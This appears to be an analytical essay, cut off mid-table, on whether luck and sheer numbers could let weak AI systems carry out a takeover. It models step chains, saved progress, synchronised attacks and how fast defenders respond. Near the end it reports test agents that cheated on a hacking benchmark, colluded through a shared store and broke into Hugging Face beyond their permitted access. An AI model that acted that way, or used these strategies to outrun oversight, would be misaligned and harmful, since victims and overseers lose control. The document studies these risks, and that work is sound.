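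On Tier 4, the hardest level, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in one run. The cheaper, standard GPT-5.4 matched that score when Epoch AI ran it ten times and counted every problem it solved at least once. The two systems are of the same generation, so the gap between them was presumably smaller than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. At the time, all runs by all models had together solved 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, or 42%.

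A newer model can improve on an older one by solving more reliably what the older one solved occasionally, or by solving what it never did. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, separated these two kinds of improvement by giving successive OpenAI and Anthropic models the same tasks several times. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, solved those tasks more reliably on five, and used fewer tokens per solution on only four. The gains in reach were largest on FrontierMath, where only 12 problems were available, and on a set of hacking exercises. The best-of-many argument is about single lucky successes, which this measure of reach excludes, so it may understate what an older model could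 do with a great many tries.

Unsolved problems give the sharpest contrast between one budgeted run and many attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 significant open questions posed by Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none.

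Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, compared with about $20,000 on the single budgeted run, or roughly eleven times as much for two and a half times as many solutions. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems and in none of its 172 attempts at the others. Two to five tries per problem could easily miss a 5% chance of success, but the pattern resembles the one in software repairs, where the same agent tends to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same task.

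Repetition was only part of the gain, because the budget also grew. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original budget would have cut all of them off. Repeating the $300 attempt might eventually have produced cheaper solutions, but Epoch AI's results don't establish that. Epoch AI cautions that the extra attempts were unsystematic and don't count as a benchmark score.

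### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. With 32 steps in sequence, it resembles a long plan more than a mathematics question does. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on a 32-step attack. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run by any of the seven, at any budget, completed 22 steps. Two months later, the average run of a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, also completed 22, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s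 cyber capabilities*. Three of its ten runs completed all 32, which no model had done before.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have since tested more models. The table combines their results for runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
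| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | not given | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the figures for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives those for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the same assessment, updated in August, the most capable American models average 28.5 steps, and the two best success rates are 6 and 7 runs out of 10.

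Kimi K3's typical run stops about halfway, but one of its ten runs completed the attack. If its true chance per run is 10%, ten runs have a 65% chance of at least one complete attack. Ten runs are too few to estimate that chance precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with anything from about 0.3% to 45%. Opus 4.6 completed no run, but a model with a 26% chance per run would also fail ten times in a row about once in twenty. For the same reason, the newer Mythos Preview's six successes against the first version's three can't establish that it is better at this task. Better evidence is that it also finished AISI's second simulated attack in three of ten runs, while the first version had never finished it.

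The range is also easier than a real network in ways that favour repeated tries. It has no defenders, models aren't penalised for setting off alerts, and the designers built in a path to the end. Every run begins with access to the network. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems. In July 2026 AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may overstate the models' skill.

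Newer models have also scored higher on other hacking tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

### More runs or longer ones

On the simulated network, one long run achieves more than several short runs that use the same total computation. Increasing a run's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised the number of completed steps by up to 59%. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as much computation as one run of 100 million, but all ten would have ended before the last step.

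McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that splitting a fixed budget among parallel tries helped most on questions a model answers without using anything outside the conversation. It helped least on tasks where the model's actions have lasting effects on its environment, such as editing files on a computer, and a takeover would be this kind of task.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that, on smaller hacking exercises, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million.

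In the same example, success rates averaged over many tasks aren't enough to show whether one long run or many short ones would work better. The long run uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If the model has a 5% chance on each task, 25 independent short runs succeed at least once 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long run. But if the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others, 25 short runs still solve only 5%.

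Feedback also affects how much models gain from repeated tries. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly within one run, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25 percentage points with that feedback and 9 without it. On FrontierMath it added only 6 points on average, and models got 90% of that gain within three submissions. An AI planning a decisive act couldn't ask anyone whether its plan was correct before carrying it out.

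Extra runs are cheap compared with the people or equipment that a human attack of this length would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the tries are independent, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one try divided by its chance of success. At $85 a run, that is $850 if the chance is one in ten and $85 million if it is one in a million. A low price per run doesn't help if the model has no chance of success, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest of the three, got less far on this range than models released months earlier.

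### What a 50% time horizon leaves out

Many summaries of AI progress use the time horizon, a measure from the research non-profit METR. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that typically take skilled people eight hours. Ten tries would not necessarily make such a model almost certain to succeed, because the 50% is an average over tasks and has the same ambiguity as the 5% in AISI's example.

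If a model had an independent 50% chance of success on each try at any eight-hour task, ten tries would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. If it always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, ten tries would succeed on 50% of them, the same as one try. Research on coding agents found a correlation of about 0.8 between repeated attempts at software repairs. In a beta-binomial model, that correlation gives a 64% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The AI model would have the same time horizon in all three cases, because it would solve half of eight-hour tasks on a single try.

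The horizon also depends on how evaluators run the model. METR (2026) treats taking the best of several tries as one way of getting results out of a system, so evaluators have to report whether a horizon includes it. They also have to report the token budget they chose. AISI measures the horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Without a cap, models succeeded so often on AISI's tasks that it couldn't calculate a horizon.

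The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are unlike a decisive act. Most are well-specified jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. METR compares a model with an eight-hour horizon to a new employee or remote contractor who lacks background knowledge, not to an experienced professional doing a normal day's work.

For the best-of-many argument, a more useful figure than the 50% horizon would be the length of task at which a model succeeds 1% of the time, or once in a million tries. That length must be greater than the 50% horizon, because success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, but by an unknown amount. Fitting a curve to the existing results would give an estimate, but AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI says its tasks aren't long enough to show how sharply the best models' reliability falls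 on longer work. Evaluators would need much longer tasks, and hundreds of runs at each, to measure even the 1% figure.

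## Can luck stand in for competence in a long plan?

The simplest model of a plan too long for anyone to test is a chain of k steps. Each step succeeds independently with probability q, and one failed step ends the attempt. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability q^k, and it takes 1/q^k attempts on average to get the first success.

### Unbroken chains and saved progress

In a chain of 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated network attack, a modest drop in q multiplies the number of tries enormously.

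| Chance per step, q | Chance that one try succeeds | Average tries at the whole plan | Average tries at single steps, if progress is saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 29 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 0.08% | 1,260 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 0.001% | 90,000 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 4.3 billion | 64 |

Extra copies make up for unreliability only slowly. For a 63% chance that at least one copy gets through all 32 steps, a thousand independent copies need a per-step success rate q of about 81%, a million need 65%, and a billion need 52%. Raising q from 70% to 80% helps as much as running 72 times as many copies.

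The last column assumes instead that the AI can save its progress after each step, so after a failure it has to repeat only the step that failed. Each step takes 1/q tries on average, so the chain takes k/q. At q = 0.5 that is 64 tries at single steps, while an AI that starts over after every failure needs 4.3 billion tries at the whole plan.

Even occasional saving removes most of the difficulty. Suppose an AI with q = 0.5 can save after every eighth step. Each block of eight steps takes 256 tries on average, so the four blocks take about a thousand in total.

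Copies can also share their saved progress. If a thousand copies each have a 1% chance of success at any step and work separately, the chance that a given copy completes 32 steps is 1 in 10^64. If instead they all try the same step and whichever succeeds passes its result to the rest, at least one gets through that step 99.996% of the time. Repeating this for each step, they finish all 32 steps in 32 rounds with a probability of about 99.9%. Luck then replaces competence almost completely, provided that the copies can tell which of them succeeded and that their attempts are independent.

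### Which plans allow saving

Some progress remains after a failure. A stolen password still works the next day if nobody has changed it. Money stays in an account, and software that finally runs can be copied to every other instance of the AI. An AI could try such steps repeatedly, as long as defenders didn't notice.

Other steps allow only one attempt. An AI that tries to bribe an official can't withdraw the offer once the official has reported it, and an armed attack reveals the attacker to everyone. Most takeover plans would presumably combine a long preparation that allows retries with a short final stretch that doesn't. If 29 of the 32 steps allow retries and the last three must each succeed on the first try, an AI with q = 0.5 has a one-in-eight chance of completing those three. The number of steps in a plan is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty unless we know which ones an attacker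 can repeat.

An AI can get much of the benefit of saving its progress by repairing its own mistakes. If it notices and repairs a share r of its failed steps, each step succeeds with probability q + (1 − q)r. At q = 0.7 and r = 0.5 this is 0.85, and the 32-step chain takes 181 tries on average instead of 90,000. If the AI repairs nine mistakes in ten, the average is below three. Repairing mistakes is itself a form of competence, though, so the AI needs less luck because it is more skilled.

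How well an AI can repair its mistakes depends on the task as well as the model. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, unless the task is trivial for the model. For every model tested, success declined most steeply on a cipher task, because one misapplied edit near the start spoils all the later steps however well the model reasons afterwards. Most models declined more gently on a ledger task. The structure of the task seemed to matter almost as much as the ability of the model.

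METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by GPT-4 with failed runs by a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. But agents still struggled in messy settings without clear feedback. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the difficulty with feedback would remain in a takeover, because a program that fails usually produces an error message, while a person who has seen through a lie may not show it.

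### Does the risk of failure stay the same?

The chain model assumes a constant risk at every step. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) makes the same assumption about METR's tasks. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a human, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. That amount is the agent's half-life, and it equals the agent's 50% time horizon.

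A model would succeed about once in a million tries at a task twenty half-lives long, because twenty halvings cut its chance of success by a factor of about a million. For a model with an eight-hour horizon, that would be 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

METR fits a different curve, in which success falls much more slowly as tasks get longer. In one version of that curve, a model with an eight-hour horizon would still succeed once in a million tries at a task of eight million hours, or some 4,000 working years. The two curves are hard to tell apart at the success rates people usually measure. But a constant risk of failure would make the 50% horizon about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, and METR found it to be 4 to 6 times as long.

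According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If that were true of a takeover, an AI that had survived the early steps would have a better chance at each later one, so luck would get it further than q^k implies.

Zhao argues that the time-horizon curve can't support this conclusion. Its shape, like the power law for coverage, may arise because tasks differ in difficulty. The long tasks an agent still completes are mostly easy ones, so the risk of failure seems to fall on the average curve even if it is constant within every task.

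Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a task both succeed about as often as one run of a task twice as long. If the average risk falls as the task proceeds, the single task with the same success rate is more than twice as long, and if the risk rises, it is less than twice as long. In METR's public data, Zhao found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely on the side of falling risk. For the five frontier models in METR's first release, the intervals lay entirely on the side of rising risk when Zhao compared runs from different batches. In METR's later release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times.

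This test rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, above all that a long task is like a short one, only longer. An alternative explanation is that the time a task takes humans is a loose measure of its difficulty for an AI, so that an AI nearly always succeeds at some tasks and almost never at others. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Under either explanation, the long tail of the average curve would come from long tasks that happen to be easy, and a million more tries at a hard one would do little for an attacker.

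### What the winner looks like

Suppose that one AI system out of many does succeed. How able is it likely to be? A simple model makes each system's result the sum of its ability and its luck, both normally distributed and unrelated to each other. When two such parts add up to a total, the best guess is that each contributed in proportion to its variance. If a is the standard deviation of ability and l that of luck, the expected share of luck in the top result is

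l² / (a² + l²).

This share doesn't depend on the number of systems. With more systems, the winner is abler and luckier in the same proportion.

| Spread of luck compared with spread of ability | Share of luck in the top result | Average ability of the winner among 1,000 systems, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 10% | 3.1 |
| One half | 20% | 2.9 |
| Equal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Double | 80% | 1.4 |
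| Triple | 90% | 1.0 |

The most capable of the 1,000 systems is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in ability, so once luck varies as much as ability, the winner is usually some other system. For exact copies of one model, a is zero and luck accounts for the whole difference.

The result depends on the shape of the distributions. If luck has a heavier tail than ability, the most extreme results are mostly luck. Luck can also decide who wins when ability has a ceiling. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, published a simulation of 10,000 investors with random amounts of skill and luck, in which success depended 95% on skill. The accompanying article concludes that luck still dominates at the extremes. Luck does decide the ranking among the most skilled investors, but a poor investor doesn't win. The winner in such a simulation should have a skill score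 of about 99.9 out of 100, and only about 14 of the other investors should be more skilled.

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, simulated five million players of a 50-round game in which success in one round made success in the next more likely. Players differed in skill and in how strongly each round affected the next. Those with the very best scores were often less skilled than those just below them, because an extreme score is evidence that each round strongly affected the next for that player, so an early success led to many more.

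A simpler game shows why. Suppose each player plays 50 rounds, and their chance of winning a round is their skill, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For half the players, each round is a separate try. For the other half, the result of the first round counts for all 50. A player with 45 wins must be in the first group, and such players have an average skill of 0.88. Nearly all players with 50 wins are in the second group and needed to win just the first round, so the average skill of everyone with 50 wins is only 0.68.

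Something similar could happen with judgement. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of a poor forecaster, since people who make wild predictions are the ones who sometimes get one right. An AI that tries a takeover against terrible odds and wins may have misjudged the odds, like the overconfident early attackers in titotal's simulations.

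Evidence from earnings is mixed on whether the highest earners are less able than those just below them. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used Swedish records of 59,000 men who had taken a test for military service. Test scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. This is roughly the pattern Denrell and Liu would expect.

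But Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2025), in *Steeper at the Top*, found the opposite in Finland and Norway, using records of over 350,000 men in each country. The link between earnings and test scores was steepest among the highest earners, and men with the lowest scores were almost absent from the top group, as reported in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The top 1% averaged one standard deviation above men with median earnings. So even in a field where success leads to more success, the most successful may still be the most able on average. However, earnings reflect years of repeated tests, while a takeover attempt might be a single try, which leaves more room for luck.

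### Does a lucky success last?

A lucky winner usually can't repeat its performance. If luck and ability vary equally, the winner among 1,000 systems would have about a 3% chance of matching its own score on a second try with fresh luck. Whether that matters depends on what the first success achieves.

Some acts require nothing more from the attacker once they are done. For example, a pathogen that passes from person to person can spread without further help from whoever released it. People might still contain it, but the attacker's skill would play no part in that. For such acts, the attacker only has to get through the chain of steps once.

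An AI that seized control would have to keep succeeding to hold it. If it faced one challenge every month and fended off 95% of them, its chance of lasting ten years would be about 0.2%. At 99.9%, the chance would be 89%. An AI that won by luck would therefore need to be far more reliable afterwards than it was while seizing control. If it later lost control, its takeover might not meet the definition of a decisive act, however many people it had killed.

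The monthly odds could improve, though, because power makes it easier to keep power. An AI that had disarmed its opponents would face fewer and weaker challenges. The effects of luck can also last without violence. Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* gives the example of Microsoft, which got an early introduction to IBM's chairman and then gained from customers who chose its products for compatibility. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that an organisation trying to pick the abler of two people does best to favour the one who performs well early, even when chance affects the results far more than the difference in ability does. Early luck therefore counts for more than late luck. A developer that gave more tools and access to whichever AI did well first would also be favouring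 the early performer.

In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) give evidence that one lucky act can have lasting consequences. They collected 298 assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from other countries, so Jones and Olken compared successful attempts with failed ones. Once an attempt is under way, they argue, its result depends largely on chance, such as whether a bullet hits a vital organ.

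Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt, and the change tended to last. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect. Successful assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts.

The study partly supports the idea that luck is enough. The killers needed no skill after the shot, and their success changed some countries for years. But they couldn't choose the result. Success shifted the probability of a move to democracy by 13 points, so most assassinations of autocrats didn't lead to democracy. The effect also appeared only in countries where one person held most of the power. An AI that wanted to rule, rather than cause damage, would get much less from an act like this.

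### Many weak actors or a few able ones

The question of whether numbers can outweigh ability also comes up in research on biological attacks. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether the many people with few resources pose a greater danger than the few with many. They model an attack as a risk chain, a series of independent steps that must all succeed. An actor's chance of success at each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero to near one. Power follows a power law across actors, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

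If an attack happened in this model, the perpetrator would most likely be a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are more numerous. As the chain of steps gets shorter, weaker actors become the more likely perpetrators. A simplified example with two groups shows how fast this happens, using the expected number of successes if everyone tried.

| Steps in the chain | 1,000,000 weak actors, 10% per step | 100 strong actors, 90% per step |
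|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 90 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 35 |

Each additional step divides the weak group's successes by ten and the strong group's by 1.1. The weak group outnumbers the strong group ten thousand to one, but that advantage disappears at the fifth step.

Only the steps an actor can't retry matter. An actor who can repeat a step until it works, or buy the finished result, has in effect removed that step from the chain. Saved progress therefore shifts the danger from capable actors to numerous weak ones. The same applies to AI systems, where copies of an ordinary model are the weak actors and one exceptional system is the strong one.

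When the steps are unequal, the hardest one limits actors most. In a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, Montague (2023) stresses that one step much harder than the rest might overturn their conclusion and make large programmes the main threat. Montague takes their conclusion to be that amateurs, as a class, pose most of the danger. That fits Sandberg and Nelson's result for short chains better than their main result, which already points to powerful actors.

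Laboratory skill may be a step of this kind. In the Combating Terrorism Center's interview *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy compares work in a biological laboratory to a trade, historically learned almost by apprenticeship. If he is right, having the instructions doesn't mean that a beginner can carry them out. A beginner's chance of success at the practical steps starts close to zero and rises with practice, which takes time and a place to practise, so adding more beginners wouldn't make up for the missing skill.

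### When luck is enough

As a rough rule, at least one of n independent copies is likely to succeed by luck if n × q^m is at least 1, where m is the number of steps that must succeed in one unbroken run. The table gives the longest run for which the chance that at least one copy succeeds is about 63%.

| Chance per step | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies | 1 billion copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
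| 50% | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
| 70% | 19 steps | 39 steps | 58 steps |
| 90% | 66 steps | 131 steps | 197 steps |

For copies of a given competence, every thousandfold increase in their number adds the same number of steps to the longest plan that one of them is likely to complete. The increase adds more steps when the copies are more competent, so incompetent systems gain very little from being numerous.

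Luck is enough when the stretch that must go without error is short enough, by the table's figures, for some attempt to succeed, when preparation can continue unnoticed through many failures, and when the act needs no follow-up. The best fit is the release of something that spreads by itself, after long, hidden preparation that allows retries. A population of mediocre systems could then do what none of them could do reliably.

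Luck can't stand in for competence in a plan that has many steps in a row with only one attempt at each, or that ends in holding power against people who can still resist. It also can't if some step is beyond every copy of the AI. Longer plans are more likely to include such a step, because each added step might hit a blind spot that all the copies share. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being impossible for the base model, the chance that a plan contains no impossible step is 72% for 32 steps, 37% for 100 steps and 5% for 300 steps. The plan's chance of success can't be higher than these figures, even if the AI can save its progress, because retrying an impossible step never works.

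Nobody knows how many unrepeatable steps a takeover would have, so we can't say which verdict is right. Defenders can still add more of these steps. A new safeguard that stops nine attempts in ten cancels a tenfold increase in copies, as long as an AI that fails to get past it can't try again.

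## Do failed attempts spoil later ones?

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the chances of later ones. But a failure may lead people to shut down the other copies, close the route that was tried or stop running such systems. It may also leave behind something that helps the next attempt. A long series of attempts can therefore be much more or much less dangerous than the formula implies.

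### When a failure can end the series

Suppose attempts come one after another, each succeeds with chance p, and each failure has a chance d of provoking a response that ends all further attempts. Let S be the chance that some attempt succeeds.

1. The first attempt succeeds with probability p.
2. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails and provokes no response. Everything is then as it was at the start, so the chance of eventual success is S again.
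3. In the remaining cases it fails and provokes a response, and there are no later attempts.
4. Adding these up gives S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S.
5. Solving for S gives S = p / (p + d − pd).

If p is 1% and half of all failures bring a response, S is 0.01/0.505, or about 2%. If only one failure in a hundred brings a response, S is 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%.

| Chance of success per try | d = 50% | d = 10% | d = 1% | d = 0.1% |
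|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| One in a million | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula. With p at 1% and d at 50%, the series lasts two attempts on average, so it makes no difference whether a hundred copies or a billion are waiting their turn. When p and d are both small, S is close to p/(p + d), which depends only on whether a success or an effective response is likely to come first.

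The bottom row matters most for the best-of-many argument, which relies on large numbers of very weak attempts. A million attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, have a 63% chance of at least one success if failures have no consequences. If one failure in a thousand provokes a response that ends the series, the chance is 0.1%, however many attempts were planned. In this model, weak systems are dangerous only if such responses are about as rare as successes.

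d is smaller than the chance that somebody notices a failure, because somebody must also understand what it means and then do something that stops all the other attempts. If the chances of noticing, understanding and stopping are 50%, 20% and 30%, d is only 3%, and at p = 1% the chance of eventual success is 25%. The response also has to last. If people relax after each scare, the attempts start again, and enough scares bring the risk back towards what the original formula gives.

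### Attempts launched together

The detection formula applies only if people have time to respond between attempts. If a hundred copies strike at the same moment, no failure can warn anyone in time, and the simple formula applies again. At p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is then 63%, even if every failure would have brought a crackdown. If the copies instead strike in successive groups of ten and half of all failures bring a response, the chance is only 9.6%, because a group that fails almost always brings a response before the next group strikes.

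The risk depends on how many attempts an AI's copies can make before defenders react. Suppose the copies make a thousand attempts a day, each with a 0.01% chance of success. If defenders stop them after an hour, they make about 42 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.4%. If stopping them takes nine days, they make 9,000 attempts, and the chance is 59%.

Something would have to make the copies act together. They might agree on a time or react the same way to an event. For example, titotal expects the start of a crackdown to set off a rush of attacks.

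### Warning shots

In writing about AI risk, a warning shot is a failed attempt or small disaster that alerts people before a catastrophe. Warning shots are the most common reply to the best-of-many argument. If AI ability grows gradually, there will be a period in which p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is tiny. A population large enough to produce a lucky success in that period will also produce many failures first. At p = 0.1%, about 999 attempts fail on average before one succeeds, and if one failure in a hundred comes to light, people get about ten warnings. The defenders are safe only if one of those warnings is enough to make them prevent the catastrophe.

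But people may not treat a failure as a warning. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore imagines an AI that causes several thousand deaths in intensive care units. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and one victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have moved on, and they worry less the next time. Elmore concludes that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand the danger, so the public has to be persuaded beforehand.

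A comment under the essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who was reacting to threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users in 2023. Gwern wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible happened, people can decide either that they were lucky or that the danger was exaggerated. An incompetent attempt also tends to look funny. The company fixes the bug, people get used to bugs of that kind, and the next one is no longer news. Gwern points out that investigations of industrial accidents keep finding earlier faults that people ignored because nothing bad had followed.

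People can also draw the wrong lesson from failures. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a visible disaster would almost have to come from an AI much weaker than the ones they fear. If a terrorist used such an AI to make a biological weapon, developers could blame bad people and argue for quickly building a better AI to defend against pandemics.

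Another commenter on Elmore's essay thinks both sides put too much weight on public opinion. Aircraft accidents make flying safer because investigators learn in detail what went wrong, and the political will to fix it already exists. On this view, a failed attempt by an AI could be useful even if the public ignored it, as long as engineers studied it. Those engineers would need access to the records and a reason to act on them before the next attempt.

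The objections do not affect the logic of the reply, but they are reasons to think d is small. How small depends on how institutions behave.

### When failures help the next attempt

The detection formula also keeps p constant from one attempt to the next, but a failed attempt may turn up a password, a map of the target or the knowledge that one route is closed. Shared training makes copies' attempts correlated, so many copies count as fewer independent draws, which helps the defender. Sharing findings helps the attacker instead, because each agent can build on the others' attempts, and progress saved by one can shorten a long plan for all of them.

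Suppose agents share what they learn from each failure, so that the first attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, the second 0.02%, the third 0.03% and so on. After a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 40%, compared with 1% if the agents had learned nothing. Learning still helps if failures can be detected. If each failure has a 1% chance of being detected and ending the series, the chance of eventual success is about 35% with learning and 1% without it. If that chance is 10%, the figures fall to 1% and 0.1%. A quick response therefore removes most of the danger, but agents that share what they learn are still about ten times as likely to succeed.

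To search this way, agents need a place to leave what they find and some inclination to help each other. In July 2026, a large group of agents had both.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

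The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data. Some of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI says 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store.

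Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in that store and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 22% that no model had ever solved.

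The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never included such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

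The attack grew from a few individual finds.

1. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others.
2. Early on 11 July, the same agent discovered how to make a Hugging Face server hand over data that it should have kept private. A second agent confirmed the discovery and posted instructions.
3. Hundreds of agents dropped what they were doing. The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.
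4. That afternoon another agent managed to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and others spread out from there. Under 13 hours after gaining a foothold on one server, according to OpenAI, the agents had administrator access to several parts of the company's systems.

The 700 agents needed to make each find only once between them, whereas the usual formula would give the chance that one of them could have made every find alone. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone, but nobody ran the comparison.

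Some agents with little computing budget left, or whose own attempt already seemed lost, deliberately ran experiments that would probably ruin their task but that the others could learn from. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent became a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

Wijk and colleagues had to rely on other AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records. Those readers made mistakes, and the investigators warn that the summaries may overstate how impressive and well coordinated the group was. The counts and the order of events are more reliable than the descriptions of what the agents in the group were thinking.

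### Four warnings

The agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble four times before they shut the test down.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that stopped it |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents taking ExploitGym | Decided that the test could continue |
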